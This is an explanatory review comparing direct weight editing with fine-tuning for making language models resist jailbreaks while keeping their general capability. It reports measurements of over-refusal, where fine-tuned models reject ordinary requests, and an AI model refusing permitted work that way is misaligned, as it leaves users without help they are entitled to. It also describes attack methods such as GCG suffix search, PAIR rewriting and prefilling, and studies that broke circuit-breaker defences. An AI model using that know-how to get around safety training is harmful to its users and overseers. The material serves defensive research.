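# Direct weight editing compared with fine-tuning: jailbreak resistance and general capability in language models

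## What is compared and how it is measured

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Before releasing a chat model, developers usually train it further to decline requests for dangerous or abusive material. This behaviour, called refusal, is not reliable. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a request it was trained to refuse.

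The usual way to make a model harder to jailbreak is fine-tuning, which means further training by gradient descent on examples such as harmful requests paired with refusals. A direct weight edit changes only a small, chosen set of weights to alter one behaviour. The new values may come from a formula, or from training those weights while all the others stay frozen. In *EVA*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make the usual argument for editing, that fine-tuning takes a lot of computing and can make a model worse at ordinary tasks. They propose an editing method themselves, which is typical of this literature. Most of the evidence comes from openly released models of about 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and it is uncertain how far the results carry over to the largest commercial systems.

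Some jailbreaks are scenarios that people write by hand. Others come from software, and three automated attacks recur in the experiments:

- GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) uses the model's own gradients to search for a string of tokens that makes compliance more likely when it follows a harmful request.
- AutoDAN breeds readable jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm.
- PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request again and again in the light of the target's replies.

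### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. For each token, the model carries a long vector of numbers from layer to layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as a numerical code for the token, and every layer adds its output to it. Layers pass information to one another only through the residual stream.

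Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens, reading from the stream of one and writing to the stream of another. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) block works on each token separately. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the stream after layer $l$ is

$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

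where $a$ is the contribution of attention and $m$ that of the MLP.

Weight editing mostly aims at the MLP block, because its structure resembles a lookup table. The first half of the block detects patterns in the incoming stream and produces a vector of activations, the key $k$. A second matrix $W$ then converts the key into a value, $v = Wk$, and the block writes that value back into the stream. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, gave the evidence for this reading. They sampled 160 pattern detectors from a 16-layer model, collected the text that activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for regularities. The students found at least one for every detector. One responded to phrases ending in a range of times, another to television shows. (Geva and colleagues use "key" for the detector itself, a row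 of the first matrix. Editing methods use it for the activation vector that enters the second matrix.)

The second step is easy to edit because it is linear. If a certain key leads to harmful answers, an editor can change what the model writes in response by solving a linear equation for a new $W$. But the key-value picture is an interpretation, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents it as one. Geva and colleagues themselves found that a typical input activates hundreds of the 4,096 detectors in a layer. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual memory in it. A behaviour as broad as answering harmful requests is therefore unlikely to be stored in a single memory.

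### From fine-tuning to formula

Direct weight editing and fine-tuning lie on a continuum, with full fine-tuning at one end. In full fine-tuning, gradient descent repeatedly makes a small change to every weight in the model so that the desired answers become more probable.

Low-rank adaptation is a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources. *LoRA* (2021) describes freezing the original weights and training only small added matrices. A large weight matrix $W$ becomes $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, this cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. It is still fine-tuning in the ordinary sense, since the examples and the training signal are the same and the added matrices can be in every layer.

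Narrower methods train only part of the model. DINM (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*) picks the layer where safe and unsafe answers differ most and takes gradient steps only on that layer's second MLP matrix. LED trains a few layers. *SoK* (Zhao, Li and Sun, 2025), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, also describes a method that fine-tunes only "safety neurons", about 3 per cent of a model's parameters.

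At the far end, nobody trains the weights at all. ROME, the method of Meng and colleagues, rewrites a single fact. It averages activations to get a key $k_*$ for the subject of the fact. It then finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model state the new fact; this step does use gradient descent, but on the vector $v_*$ and not on the weights. A formula gives the new matrix:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

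Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and leaves exactly $v_*$, so the key now retrieves the new value. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces, and its inverse shrinks the change along directions common in those keys. EVA applies the same idea to harmful words and refusals. *Turning the Spell Around* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) introduced ROSI, which needs no optimisation. ROSI takes the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions, using 50 pairs, and adds a fixed push in that direction to the weights.

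Whether a method uses training does not determine how much of the model it changes. ROSI uses no training but alters every matrix that writes to the residual stream, while DINM uses training to alter one matrix. ROSI still counts as an edit because it pushes the output of all those matrices in a single direction.

Researchers disagree about which methods count as weight editing and which as fine-tuning. The paper that introduced DINM calls it knowledge editing. The EVA paper describes DINM and LED as methods that fine-tune layers, and it lists LED with LoRA among its "safety fine-tuning" baselines. Zhao and colleagues say LED stands for "Layer-specific Editing" but classify it as tuning. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) counts FT-L and FT-M as editing, although "FT" stands for fine-tuning and both methods train on attack prompts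 paired with safe responses.

Whether editing appears to outperform fine-tuning depends on how each method is classified. If EVA outperforms LED, for example, a reader who classes LED as fine-tuning will count the result in favor of editing, while a reader who classes it as an edit will conclude only that one edit outperformed another. Under the definition given earlier, which is based on how many weights are free to change, DINM and LED are edits and should be compared with full fine-tuning and LoRA.

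Some evidence suggests that confining changes to a small part of the model itself does much to preserve general capability. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model new facts by fine-tuning it at 160 locations, one at a time. Training a single MLP matrix preserved general capability better than training a whole layer, and full-parameter training disrupted it so badly that they dropped that condition. They also found that earlier editing studies had weakened fine-tuning by training on each example until the model learned it before moving to the next. When they instead cycled repeatedly through all the examples, as in ordinary training, the success rate of FT-M on one set of facts rose from 75.3 to 99.7 per cent. Fine-tuning baselines in editing papers may therefore be weaker than they need to be. However, these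 were factual updates, and refusal may respond differently.

### Two separate questions

Comparisons of editing and fine-tuning conflate two questions that a model's user might have. One is whether an edit made for safety adds as much jailbreak resistance as fine-tuning does, without losing more capability. Most of the methods just described are meant to answer this question.

The other question is whether a model keeps its jailbreak resistance when someone changes it for a different reason, such as a hospital fine-tuning a chat model on medical text or a company editing a few outdated facts, without intending to change how it refuses. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), a version of Llama-2-7B-chat fine-tuned on medical data scored 31 under GCG attack, and writing the original model's refusal direction back into its weights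 cut that to 4. Later fine-tuning can also overwrite edits. According to *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), this can happen because factual edits make only small, local changes to a model's activations, while fine-tuning shifts them more broadly.

Adding jailbreak resistance and keeping it through later fine-tuning are separate tests, and a method can do well on one and badly on the other. An edit that adds resistance easily is of limited use if the next round of fine-tuning removes it.

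### Measuring resistance

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of jailbreak attempts that draw a harmful answer, so lower is safer. Each ASR depends on a judge, meaning the person or program that labels the answers, and on a rule for counting attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write a common version as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, t \le K : J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right]$$

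Here $n$ is the number of harmful requests, $K$ is the number of attempts allowed on each, and $J$ equals 1 when the judge marks answer $y_{it}$ to request $q_i$ as a success. A request counts as a success if at least one of its $K$ attempts succeeds. If every attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance, raising $K$ from 1 to 90 raises the expected success rate from 1 per cent to about 60 per cent, with no change in the model or the attack.

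The choice of judge matters at least as much. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A judge that only checked for the absence of stock refusal phrases gave the attack an ASR of 96.0 per cent. A language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were gave it 2.7 per cent. On one of the three target models, 31 of the 50 final responses had only translated the request back into English. No one kind of judge is always stricter. For an attack that wraps requests in science fiction, a trained classifier gave an ASR of zero and the language model gave 37.3 per cent.

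Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, conclude that two attack success rates (ASRs) are comparable when both are valid estimates of the same quantity. That largely rules out comparing figures from different papers. Comparisons within a single paper, where every defence faces the same attacks and judge, are safer. They also question using refusal as a measure of safety.

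Editing papers often report the reverse figure, defence success: the share of attacks that get a safe answer after the edit. In SafeEdit, the benchmark that accompanies DINM, Wang and colleagues combined 540 harmful questions with 48 attack prompts, and they measure defence success on the same input that guided the edit. That is a lenient test, so they also measure defence generalisation in four ways:

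- the harmful question alone, with no attack prompt
- the same question with a different attack prompt
- a different question with the same attack prompt
- a different question with a different attack prompt

An edited model can be much safer against the attacks used for editing than against new ones. After an FT-L edit, Llama-2-7B-chat gave safe answers to 97.7 per cent of the attacks used for editing. When both the question and the attack prompt were new, it gave safe answers to 38.8 per cent, compared with 21.2 per cent for the unedited model. Answers scored as safe still need to be read, because a safety classifier may accept degenerate output, such as one word repeated over and over.

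### Measuring what the defence costs

General capability is performance on ordinary tasks. MT-Bench tests conversation by asking the model open-ended questions with follow-ups, and a stronger language model marks the answers out of ten. Other benchmarks have fixed answers. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, GSM8K has school-level mathematics problems, and TriviaQA has general-knowledge questions. Some studies also test summarising, or measure fluency with a score that falls when text becomes repetitive.

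Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, needs a separate measure. Abu Shairah and colleagues use benign compliance, the share of 512 everyday instructions that the model carries out. In an invented example that shows why this matters, a tester tries 200 jailbreaks and 500 harmless requests on each of two versions of the same model, protected by different defences.

| Invented example | Harmful answers (of 200) | ASR | Harmless requests refused (of 500) | Over-refusal |
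|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 120 | 60% | 5 | 1% |
| Defence A | 10 | 5% | 10 | 2% |
| Defence B | 10 | 5% | 100 | 20% |

Defences A and B have the same attack success rate (ASR), but a service with 10,000 harmless requests a day would refuse about 200 of them under A and 2,000 under B. ASR alone is not enough to compare defences, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect ASR of zero. Benign compliance alone is not enough either, because the undefended model does best on it, and a model can comply with a harmless request but answer it badly.

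After the ROSI edit, two Qwen2.5 models refused almost the same share of plainly harmful instructions (99.3 per cent for the 0.5-billion-parameter version and 99.6 per cent for the 3-billion one), but they complied with 91.4 and 98.6 per cent of benign ones. The smaller model's benign compliance had fallen by 7.2 points, yet its MMLU score fell by only half a point, from 45.8 to 45.3. Multiple-choice tests can miss over-refusal because evaluators usually score them by comparing the probabilities of the listed options, so the model cannot refuse. Over-refusal does affect scores when the model has to write its answer. Wang and colleagues found that edited versions of Mistral-7B, including the DINM one, tended to apologise when asked which city hosts the International Criminal Court, and a knowledge test counts that as an error.

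Two defences with similar ASRs can differ in capability. On Qwen2.5-7B, both LED and EVA held attack success to around 5 per cent or less in the EVA team's tests, but their MT-Bench scores were 7.87 and 8.48, against 8.82 for the unmodified model. When ASRs differ, it is fairer to adjust the defences until they are equally safe and then compare capability. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) does this for two ways of steering a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model towards refusal. At a matched rate of harmful compliance, amplifying selected internal features reduced capability much more than adding a single refusal direction. Both methods change the model's activations as it runs, not its weights, but the same procedure would work for weight edits and fine-tuning.

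## How fine-tuning builds jailbreak resistance and what it costs

Weight edits have to compete with several kinds of fine-tuning, from plain training on refusals to methods that researchers built specifically to withstand attacks. The plainest is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to predict a refusal to each harmful request, one token at a time. For a request $x$ and a refusal $y$, gradient descent lowers the loss

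$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the next token. Full fine-tuning applies this loss to every weight, and LoRA only to its added matrices, which the developer can place in chosen parts of the model. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, for example, attached them to the matrices through which attention blocks write to the residual stream.

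Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs two answers to each prompt, one preferred ($y_+$) and one rejected ($y_-$). In safety training these are usually a refusal and a harmful answer. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. Both ratios equal 1 at the start of training. The loss falls as the refusal's ratio rises relative to the harmful answer's, so it can fall even while the refusal becomes less likely, as long as the harmful answer's probability shrinks by a larger factor. DPO can train all the weights or a LoRA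 adapter.

DPO is still widely used. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred open models, lists Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 among the models whose developers used it. Jais 2's own preference data contains more than 200,000 pairs, covering conversation, Arabic, mathematics and instruction following.

DPO may resemble a direct weight edit in how it changes the model's final hidden state $h$. A model's preference between two possible next tokens depends linearly on $h$. The difference in their log-probabilities is $\langle h, v\rangle$, where $v$ is the difference between the two tokens' output vectors, so training can change the preference by shifting $h$ in one direction. On this basis, *MetaSteer* (2026) approximates the whole effect of DPO as adding a fixed vector to the hidden state. ROSI, the edit that adds a constant push towards refusal, does something similar without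 training. But the linear relation holds exactly only at the first token where the two answers differ. After that, each answer has its own context, and no single direction describes the whole difference.

### Refusals that go only a few tokens deep

Ordinary safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-chat 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1 per cent of its answers opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the instructions, but to only 2.1 per cent when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model can therefore look safe after learning little more than a few opening words. When the two models predicted the tokens of harmful answers, their predictions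 differed most over the first few tokens and much less afterwards.

This leaves the model open to prefilling, an attack in which the attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer and the model continues it. On Llama-2-7B-chat, the attack success rate was 42.1 per cent with 5 prefilled tokens and 57.0 per cent with 40.

Much of the problem comes from the training data. People who write refusals naturally refuse at once, rather than beginning to comply and then stopping. Reinforcement learning does not correct this, because it scores answers that the model generates itself. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces the harmful openings that would be penalized.

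Qi and colleagues filled the gap with artificial examples, each consisting of a harmful request, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. The loss covered only the refusal. Half the time $k$ was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it was anywhere from 1 to 100. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 256 such examples together with ordinary instructions. Prefilling with 40 tokens then succeeded 4.5 per cent of the time. The ASR of GCG fell less, from 36.5 to 18.4 per cent on the same 330 instructions. The model's win rate in AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of an older model, fell slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent.

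Later work supports the diagnosis. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a form of DPO that presents its training data in stages. Across three models, staged training suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers about three times as strongly as standard DPO, with an average of 9.0 rather than 3.3 on the paper's scale between the 20th and 100th tokens. The models also resisted prefilling better.

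When a model continues a harmful answer, its activations may still indicate that the answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, inserted it partway through an answer, and examined the activations there. These activations separated harmful from harmless answers more clearly the further the answer had gone. The activations on the answer's own tokens separated them much less clearly. Deep refusal training may therefore only need to make a model stop partway through a harmful answer, without also teaching it to recognise the harm.

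### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers train the model's internal activations rather than its output text. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that people can ask for a harmful answer in endless ways, but much the same activations produce it each time. Disrupting those activations should therefore stop attacks the developers have never seen.

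The method needs two sets of text. One contains harmful answers, often with the request removed so that the model's existing refusals do not get in the way. The other, the retain set, contains ordinary conversations, harmless requests that sound dangerous and, for models that already refuse, some refusals. Let $r_{\text{orig}}$ be the activations of the frozen original model at chosen layers and $r_{\text{cb}}$ those of the model in training. For a harmful text $x_s$ and a retained text $x_r$, the loss is

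$$\mathcal{L} = c_s\,\text{ReLU}\big(\cos(r_{\text{orig}}(x_s),\, r_{\text{cb}}(x_s))\big) + c_r\,\lVert r_{\text{orig}}(x_r) - r_{\text{cb}}(x_r)\rVert_2$$

The first term, the rerouting loss, pushes harmful activations away from their original direction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the push ends once the new activations are at right angles to the old ones. The second term keeps ordinary activations where they were. Training starts with only the rerouting term and gradually shifts to counting both terms equally. It changes only LoRA adapters, so this is fine-tuning, even though its target is as specific as that of many direct weight edits.

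On Mistral-7B-Instruct, Zou and colleagues compared circuit breakers with R2D2, a model that its developers had trained against GCG attacks.

| | Original model | R2D2 | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 |
| ASR, GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| ASR, PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| ASR, prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| Average ASR, ten settings | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |

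R2D2 did best against the attack it had trained on and much worse against PAIR. Its developers used only supervised fine-tuning, which may account for part of its lower MT-Bench score. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, circuit breakers cut the average attack success rate from 38.1 to 3.8 per cent, and the MT-Bench score went from 8.05 to 8.00. But circuit breakers also raised refusals of ordinary requests from real users, from 2.2 to 6.2 per cent on Llama-3 and from 2.0 to 3.4 per cent on Mistral.

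Those results have not held up against stronger attacks. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), Schwinn and Geisler reached an ASR of 100 per cent on both released circuit-breaker models after making three changes to one of the original attacks. That attack alters the numerical representations of the input tokens, so it needs access to the model's weights and is stronger than anything a user could type. But in *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used text to attack 12 defences, including circuit breakers, and reached an ASR above 90 per cent against most of them.

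### Latent adversarial training

Adversarial training repeatedly finds inputs that make the model misbehave and trains the model to behave well on them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls it the basic defence against jailbreaks but "not a silver bullet". It also takes a lot of compute when each input requires a GCG search, as it did for R2D2.

Latent adversarial training skips the search for text and attacks the activations. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, treat the model as two parts, $f_\theta$, which turns a request $x$ into activations, and $g_\theta$, which turns activations into an answer. The attacker looks for a small disturbance $\delta$ that makes a harmful answer $\tilde{y}$ likely, and the model then trains to give the harmless answer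 $y$ in spite of it:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*),\, y\big), \qquad \delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, \tilde{y}\big)$$

The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the disturbance small. They disturbed the residual stream at four layers, and only at the tokens of the request. For jailbreak resistance, they combined these disturbances with refusal training and a similar attack on the input codes, so the last column below shows the combined effect of all three on Llama-3-8B-instruct.

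| | Original model | Refusal training | With adversarial training added |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Benign compliance | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| ASR, PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| ASR, prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| ASR, GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

Refusal training used pairs of harmless and harmful answers to train the model towards the harmless ones and away from the harmful ones. On its own, it helped against most attacks but left the model more exposed to PAIR. Adding the adversarial steps lowered every attack success rate, but also lowered the MMLU score by about 2.5 points. The combined method took nine times as much computing as refusal training, whereas R2D2, which Sheshadri and colleagues ran on Llama-2, took more than 6,500 times as much. They also read some of the answers that their automated judge had marked as successful attacks, and estimated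 that in some cases most of them were not, so the true success rates may be lower.

Later papers build on this approach. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) attacks the model by removing the feature that triggers refusal, trains against that attack, and adds a calibration step. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains a model to keep its activations steady when a jailbreak surrounds a request. On harmful requests held out from training, this cut the attack success rate from 62.6 per cent to zero for Qwen3-8B and from 73.5 to 11.2 per cent for a small Gemma 4 model. Those figures come from fixed attack templates, which are easier to resist than attacks generated against the defended model.

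### Why fine-tuning can make a model worse

The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss measures only how well the model predicts the training answers. Gradient descent changes weights to produce refusals, but those weights also support arithmetic, translation and the model's other abilities. The loss doesn't penalize damage to those abilities. Researchers call this damage catastrophic forgetting.

Over-refusal has a related cause. If every training example ends in a refusal, the model can lower the loss by refusing everything. Narrow data make over-refusal more likely. When the harmful examples share a topic or style, the model can learn to refuse anything similar, and it may still miss harmful requests that look different. Zou and colleagues saw such misses when they trained circuit breakers on one category of harm at a time. Training on broad categories, such as illegal activities in general,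 protected against other kinds of harm better than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime.

One remedy is to mix ordinary data into the training set. Qi and colleagues gave refusals a weight of 0.2 in their loss and ordinary instructions a weight of 0.8. They had the original model write the answers to those instructions so that training would preserve its existing behaviour.

Another remedy is a KL penalty, which charges the model for drifting from the original model's outputs. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. In a typical form,

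$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}} + \lambda\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_b}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $D_b$ is a set of ordinary text and $\lambda$ sets the size of the charge. An ordinary training example tells the model only which token came next. The penalty compares the probabilities of every possible next token, so each example constrains the model more. Sheshadri and colleagues mixed in ordinary conversations for Llama-2 and used a KL penalty on the same kind of data for Llama-3, and they generally got better results with the penalty. Neither remedy protects abilities that the ordinary data do not exercise. That may be why MMLU still fell in their adversarially trained Llama-3, since the penalty applied to conversations and MMLU consists of exam questions.

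Obidov and colleagues report the most alarming recent measurements of fine-tuning's drawbacks. They trained five models on 120 examples, half harmful and half harmless, then tested them on 2,115 new harmful prompts from nine types of attack and on 500 ordinary requests.

| Model | Training | Attacks rejected | Ordinary requests accepted | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 87.5% | 99.4% | 53.1% |
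| | SFT | 97.1% | 10.4% | 24.2% |
| | LoRA | 83.4% | 93.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-7B | None | 61.7% | 99.0% | 49.2% |
| | SFT | 99.8% | 13.4% | 25.1% |
| | LoRA | 99.5% | 90.4% | 29.3% |
| OpenChat-3.5-7B | None | 43.2% | 99.4% | 63.5% |
| | SFT | 99.6% | 10.8% | 24.2% |
| | LoRA | 60.6% | 3.0% | 25.2% |
| Vicuna-13B | None | 77.8% | 97.8% | 50.4% |
| | SFT | 99.0% | 23.6% | 23.9% |
| | LoRA | 100% | 22.0% | 26.6% |
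| Gemma-3-27B | None | 85.8% | 99.8% | 72.2% |
| | SFT | 98.3% | 70.0% | 63.8% |
| | LoRA | 96.8% | 96.8% | 23.9% |

Nearly all the fine-tuned models scored close to 25 per cent on MMLU, about what guessing would score on its four-option questions. Models trained with SFT resisted jailbreaks mostly by refusing everything. LoRA had inconsistent effects. It made Llama-3.1 slightly easier to jailbreak, and it made Gemma-3 fail MMLU, although Gemma-3 still accepted ordinary requests. More data did not reliably help. Vicuna fine-tuned with LoRA on only 30 examples rejected every attack, accepted 80.6 per cent of ordinary requests and scored 49.8 per cent on MMLU.

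These losses are not typical of fine-tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-3 to refuse harmful requests without reducing its MMLU score or its compliance with benign requests, and Qi and colleagues' model lost about two points on AlpacaEval. A fall to guessing level after training on 120 examples, half of them harmless, suggests poorly chosen settings, such as too high a learning rate or too many passes over the data. Obidov and colleagues used SFT and LoRA as baselines for their own method, which freezes the weights and rescales the outputs of selected attention heads. Studies of factual editing have also used weak fine-tuning baselines. The table does show that careless fine-tuning on a small safety dataset can severely damage a model.

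Training time is a weaker objection to fine-tuning at this scale. On average, training on the 120 examples took about ten minutes with SFT and a little over seven with LoRA.

### Whether fine-tuning removes harmful features

The main theoretical argument for editing is that fine-tuning leaves the source of harmful output in place. The best-known evidence for this comes from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), in which Lee, Bai and colleagues used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, less toxic. They built 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences, and tested the model on prompts that tend to produce abusive text. The study did not test jailbreak resistance, because GPT-2 medium is not a chat model and does not refuse requests.

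They first looked for the weights that produce toxic text. An MLP block's output is a sum over its neurons,

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i\cdot x)\,v_i$$

where $x$ is the incoming residual stream, $k_i$ is the pattern that neuron $i$ detects, $v_i$ is the vector it writes back, and $\sigma$ here is the block's activation function. They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic text from the model's activations, then picked out the vectors $v_i$ that pointed most nearly in the classifier's toxic direction. Several of these raised the probability of insults and swear words. Subtracting just one of them from the residual stream lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

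DPO lowered the score further, to 0.208, but barely changed the toxic vectors. Every set of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before training, where 1 means an identical direction. Small changes across many earlier MLP blocks added up to a shift in the residual stream, which then matched the toxic neurons' patterns less well and activated them less. Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO's built-in KL constraint causes this, because it favours many small changes over a few large ones.

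Multiplying the detection patterns $k_i$ of seven toxic neurons by ten was enough to return the toxicity score to 0.458, with no loss of fluency. The researchers suggested that a more robust method might eliminate the harmful regions instead of bypassing them, perhaps by updating only the weights responsible. Many editing methods try to do this.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), who include Lee, dispute part of this account. They took models that had not had DPO and set only the toxic neurons to their post-DPO activity levels. If quieter toxic neurons explained the effect, toxicity should have fallen about as far as it does under DPO. Adjusting the 256 most toxic neurons reproduced 23.9 per cent of the reduction in GPT-2 medium, 16.5 per cent in Mistral-7B, 3.1 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5 per cent in Gemma-2-2B. Even in GPT-2 medium, the model for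 which Lee and colleagues had devised the original explanation, it left out most of the effect. The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. About half of the neurons moved the output away from toxicity and half towards it, with a net reduction.

But Yang and colleagues also found that DPO hardly changes the vectors, so the claim that toxic features survive training still holds. Their results contradict the claim that a few neurons account for DPO's effect. Turning those neurons down only as far as DPO does would probably have little effect in the larger models. Deleting them might have more, but this experiment did not test that.

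In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many MLP blocks, called experts. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) applied full fine-tuning to one such model, OLMoE. The share of harmless answers under three types of attack rose from 47, 10 and 24 per cent to at least 99 per cent. When the researchers made the fine-tuned model process the attack prompts along the original model's routes, the shares fell to 61, 54 and 55 per cent, a loss of between half and three-quarters of the gain. Much of the apparent safety had therefore come from steering attack prompts away from the experts that produce harmful answers. Fine-tuning had also changed more than the routes, since the model was still safer along the old routes than before training.

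## Training only the layers or neurons that carry harmful behaviour

If fine-tuning leaves harmful features in place, a developer could look for the weights that produce harmful answers and train only those. Developers have attempted this with several methods that use gradient descent on examples, as ordinary fine-tuning does, but freeze most of the model. Some methods train one or a few layers, and others train a small set of neurons or adjust attention heads. Nearly all the results below come from the methods' own developers, mostly on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

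### DINM: one layer and one example

DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring) needs a single attack prompt $X$, with one safe and one unsafe answer to it. Wang and colleagues pass both answers through the model and compare the residual stream after each layer. They call the layer where the two differ most the toxic layer:

$$\ell_{\text{toxic}} = \arg\max_{\ell}\,\lVert h_\ell^{\text{safe}} - h_\ell^{\text{unsafe}}\rVert_2$$

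This is a crude measure, as they acknowledge. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so differences can accumulate with depth even if the late layers have no special role. On Mistral-7B, the formula selected the last of the 32 layers in all 1,350 test cases. On Llama-2-7B-chat, which also has 32 layers, it selected layer 29 in 1,147 cases and a later layer in the rest.

Training then changes only that layer's second MLP matrix. The loss has two parts:

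$$\mathcal{L} = -c\,\log P_{W'}\big(Y_{\text{safe}}\mid [X;S]\big) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{W'}(\cdot\mid[q;S])\,\Vert\,P_{W}(\cdot\mid[q;S])\big)$$

$W$ is the original weights and $W'$ the edited ones. The first part makes the safe answer $Y_{\text{safe}}$ more likely, and the second is a KL penalty on an ordinary question $q$. The constant $c$ is 0.1, and training lasts ten steps. $S$ is a fixed instruction to answer correctly if the request is reasonable, which DINM adds to the end of every request, both in training and when the edited model is in use.

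### The comparison with fine-tuning

For the SafeEdit benchmark, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write 60 harmful questions in each of nine categories, such as illegal activities, privacy and bias. GPT-4 also wrote the safe answers, and an older OpenAI model wrote the unsafe ones. Each test case contains an attack with both answers, inputs for the four generalisation tests, and an ordinary question for the KL penalty. The benchmark has 4,050 cases for training, 2,700 for validation and 1,350 for testing. To judge answers, the researchers trained a small classifier on 1,800 human-labelled answers, and it reached about 97 per cent accuracy.

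In the main test, DINM edits a fresh copy of the model for each case, using the attack in that case, while fine-tuning trains one model on many examples and tests it on every case. Wang and colleagues therefore built an extra test set that overlaps with neither method's training data. They ran SFT and DPO on the benchmark's training cases, and averaged DINM's results over three edits, each based on a different example.

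| Model | Measure | Original | SFT | DPO | DINM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Safe answers | 65.9% | 81.3% | 84.2% | 92.2% |
| | Knowledge questions | 55.2 | 54.6 | 50.1 | 51.6 |
| | Summarising | 22.3 | 24.1 | 24.1 | 19.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Safe answers | 48.0% | 87.5% | 93.7% | 97.1% |
| | Knowledge questions | 51.2 | 10.3 | 6.1 | 42.9 |
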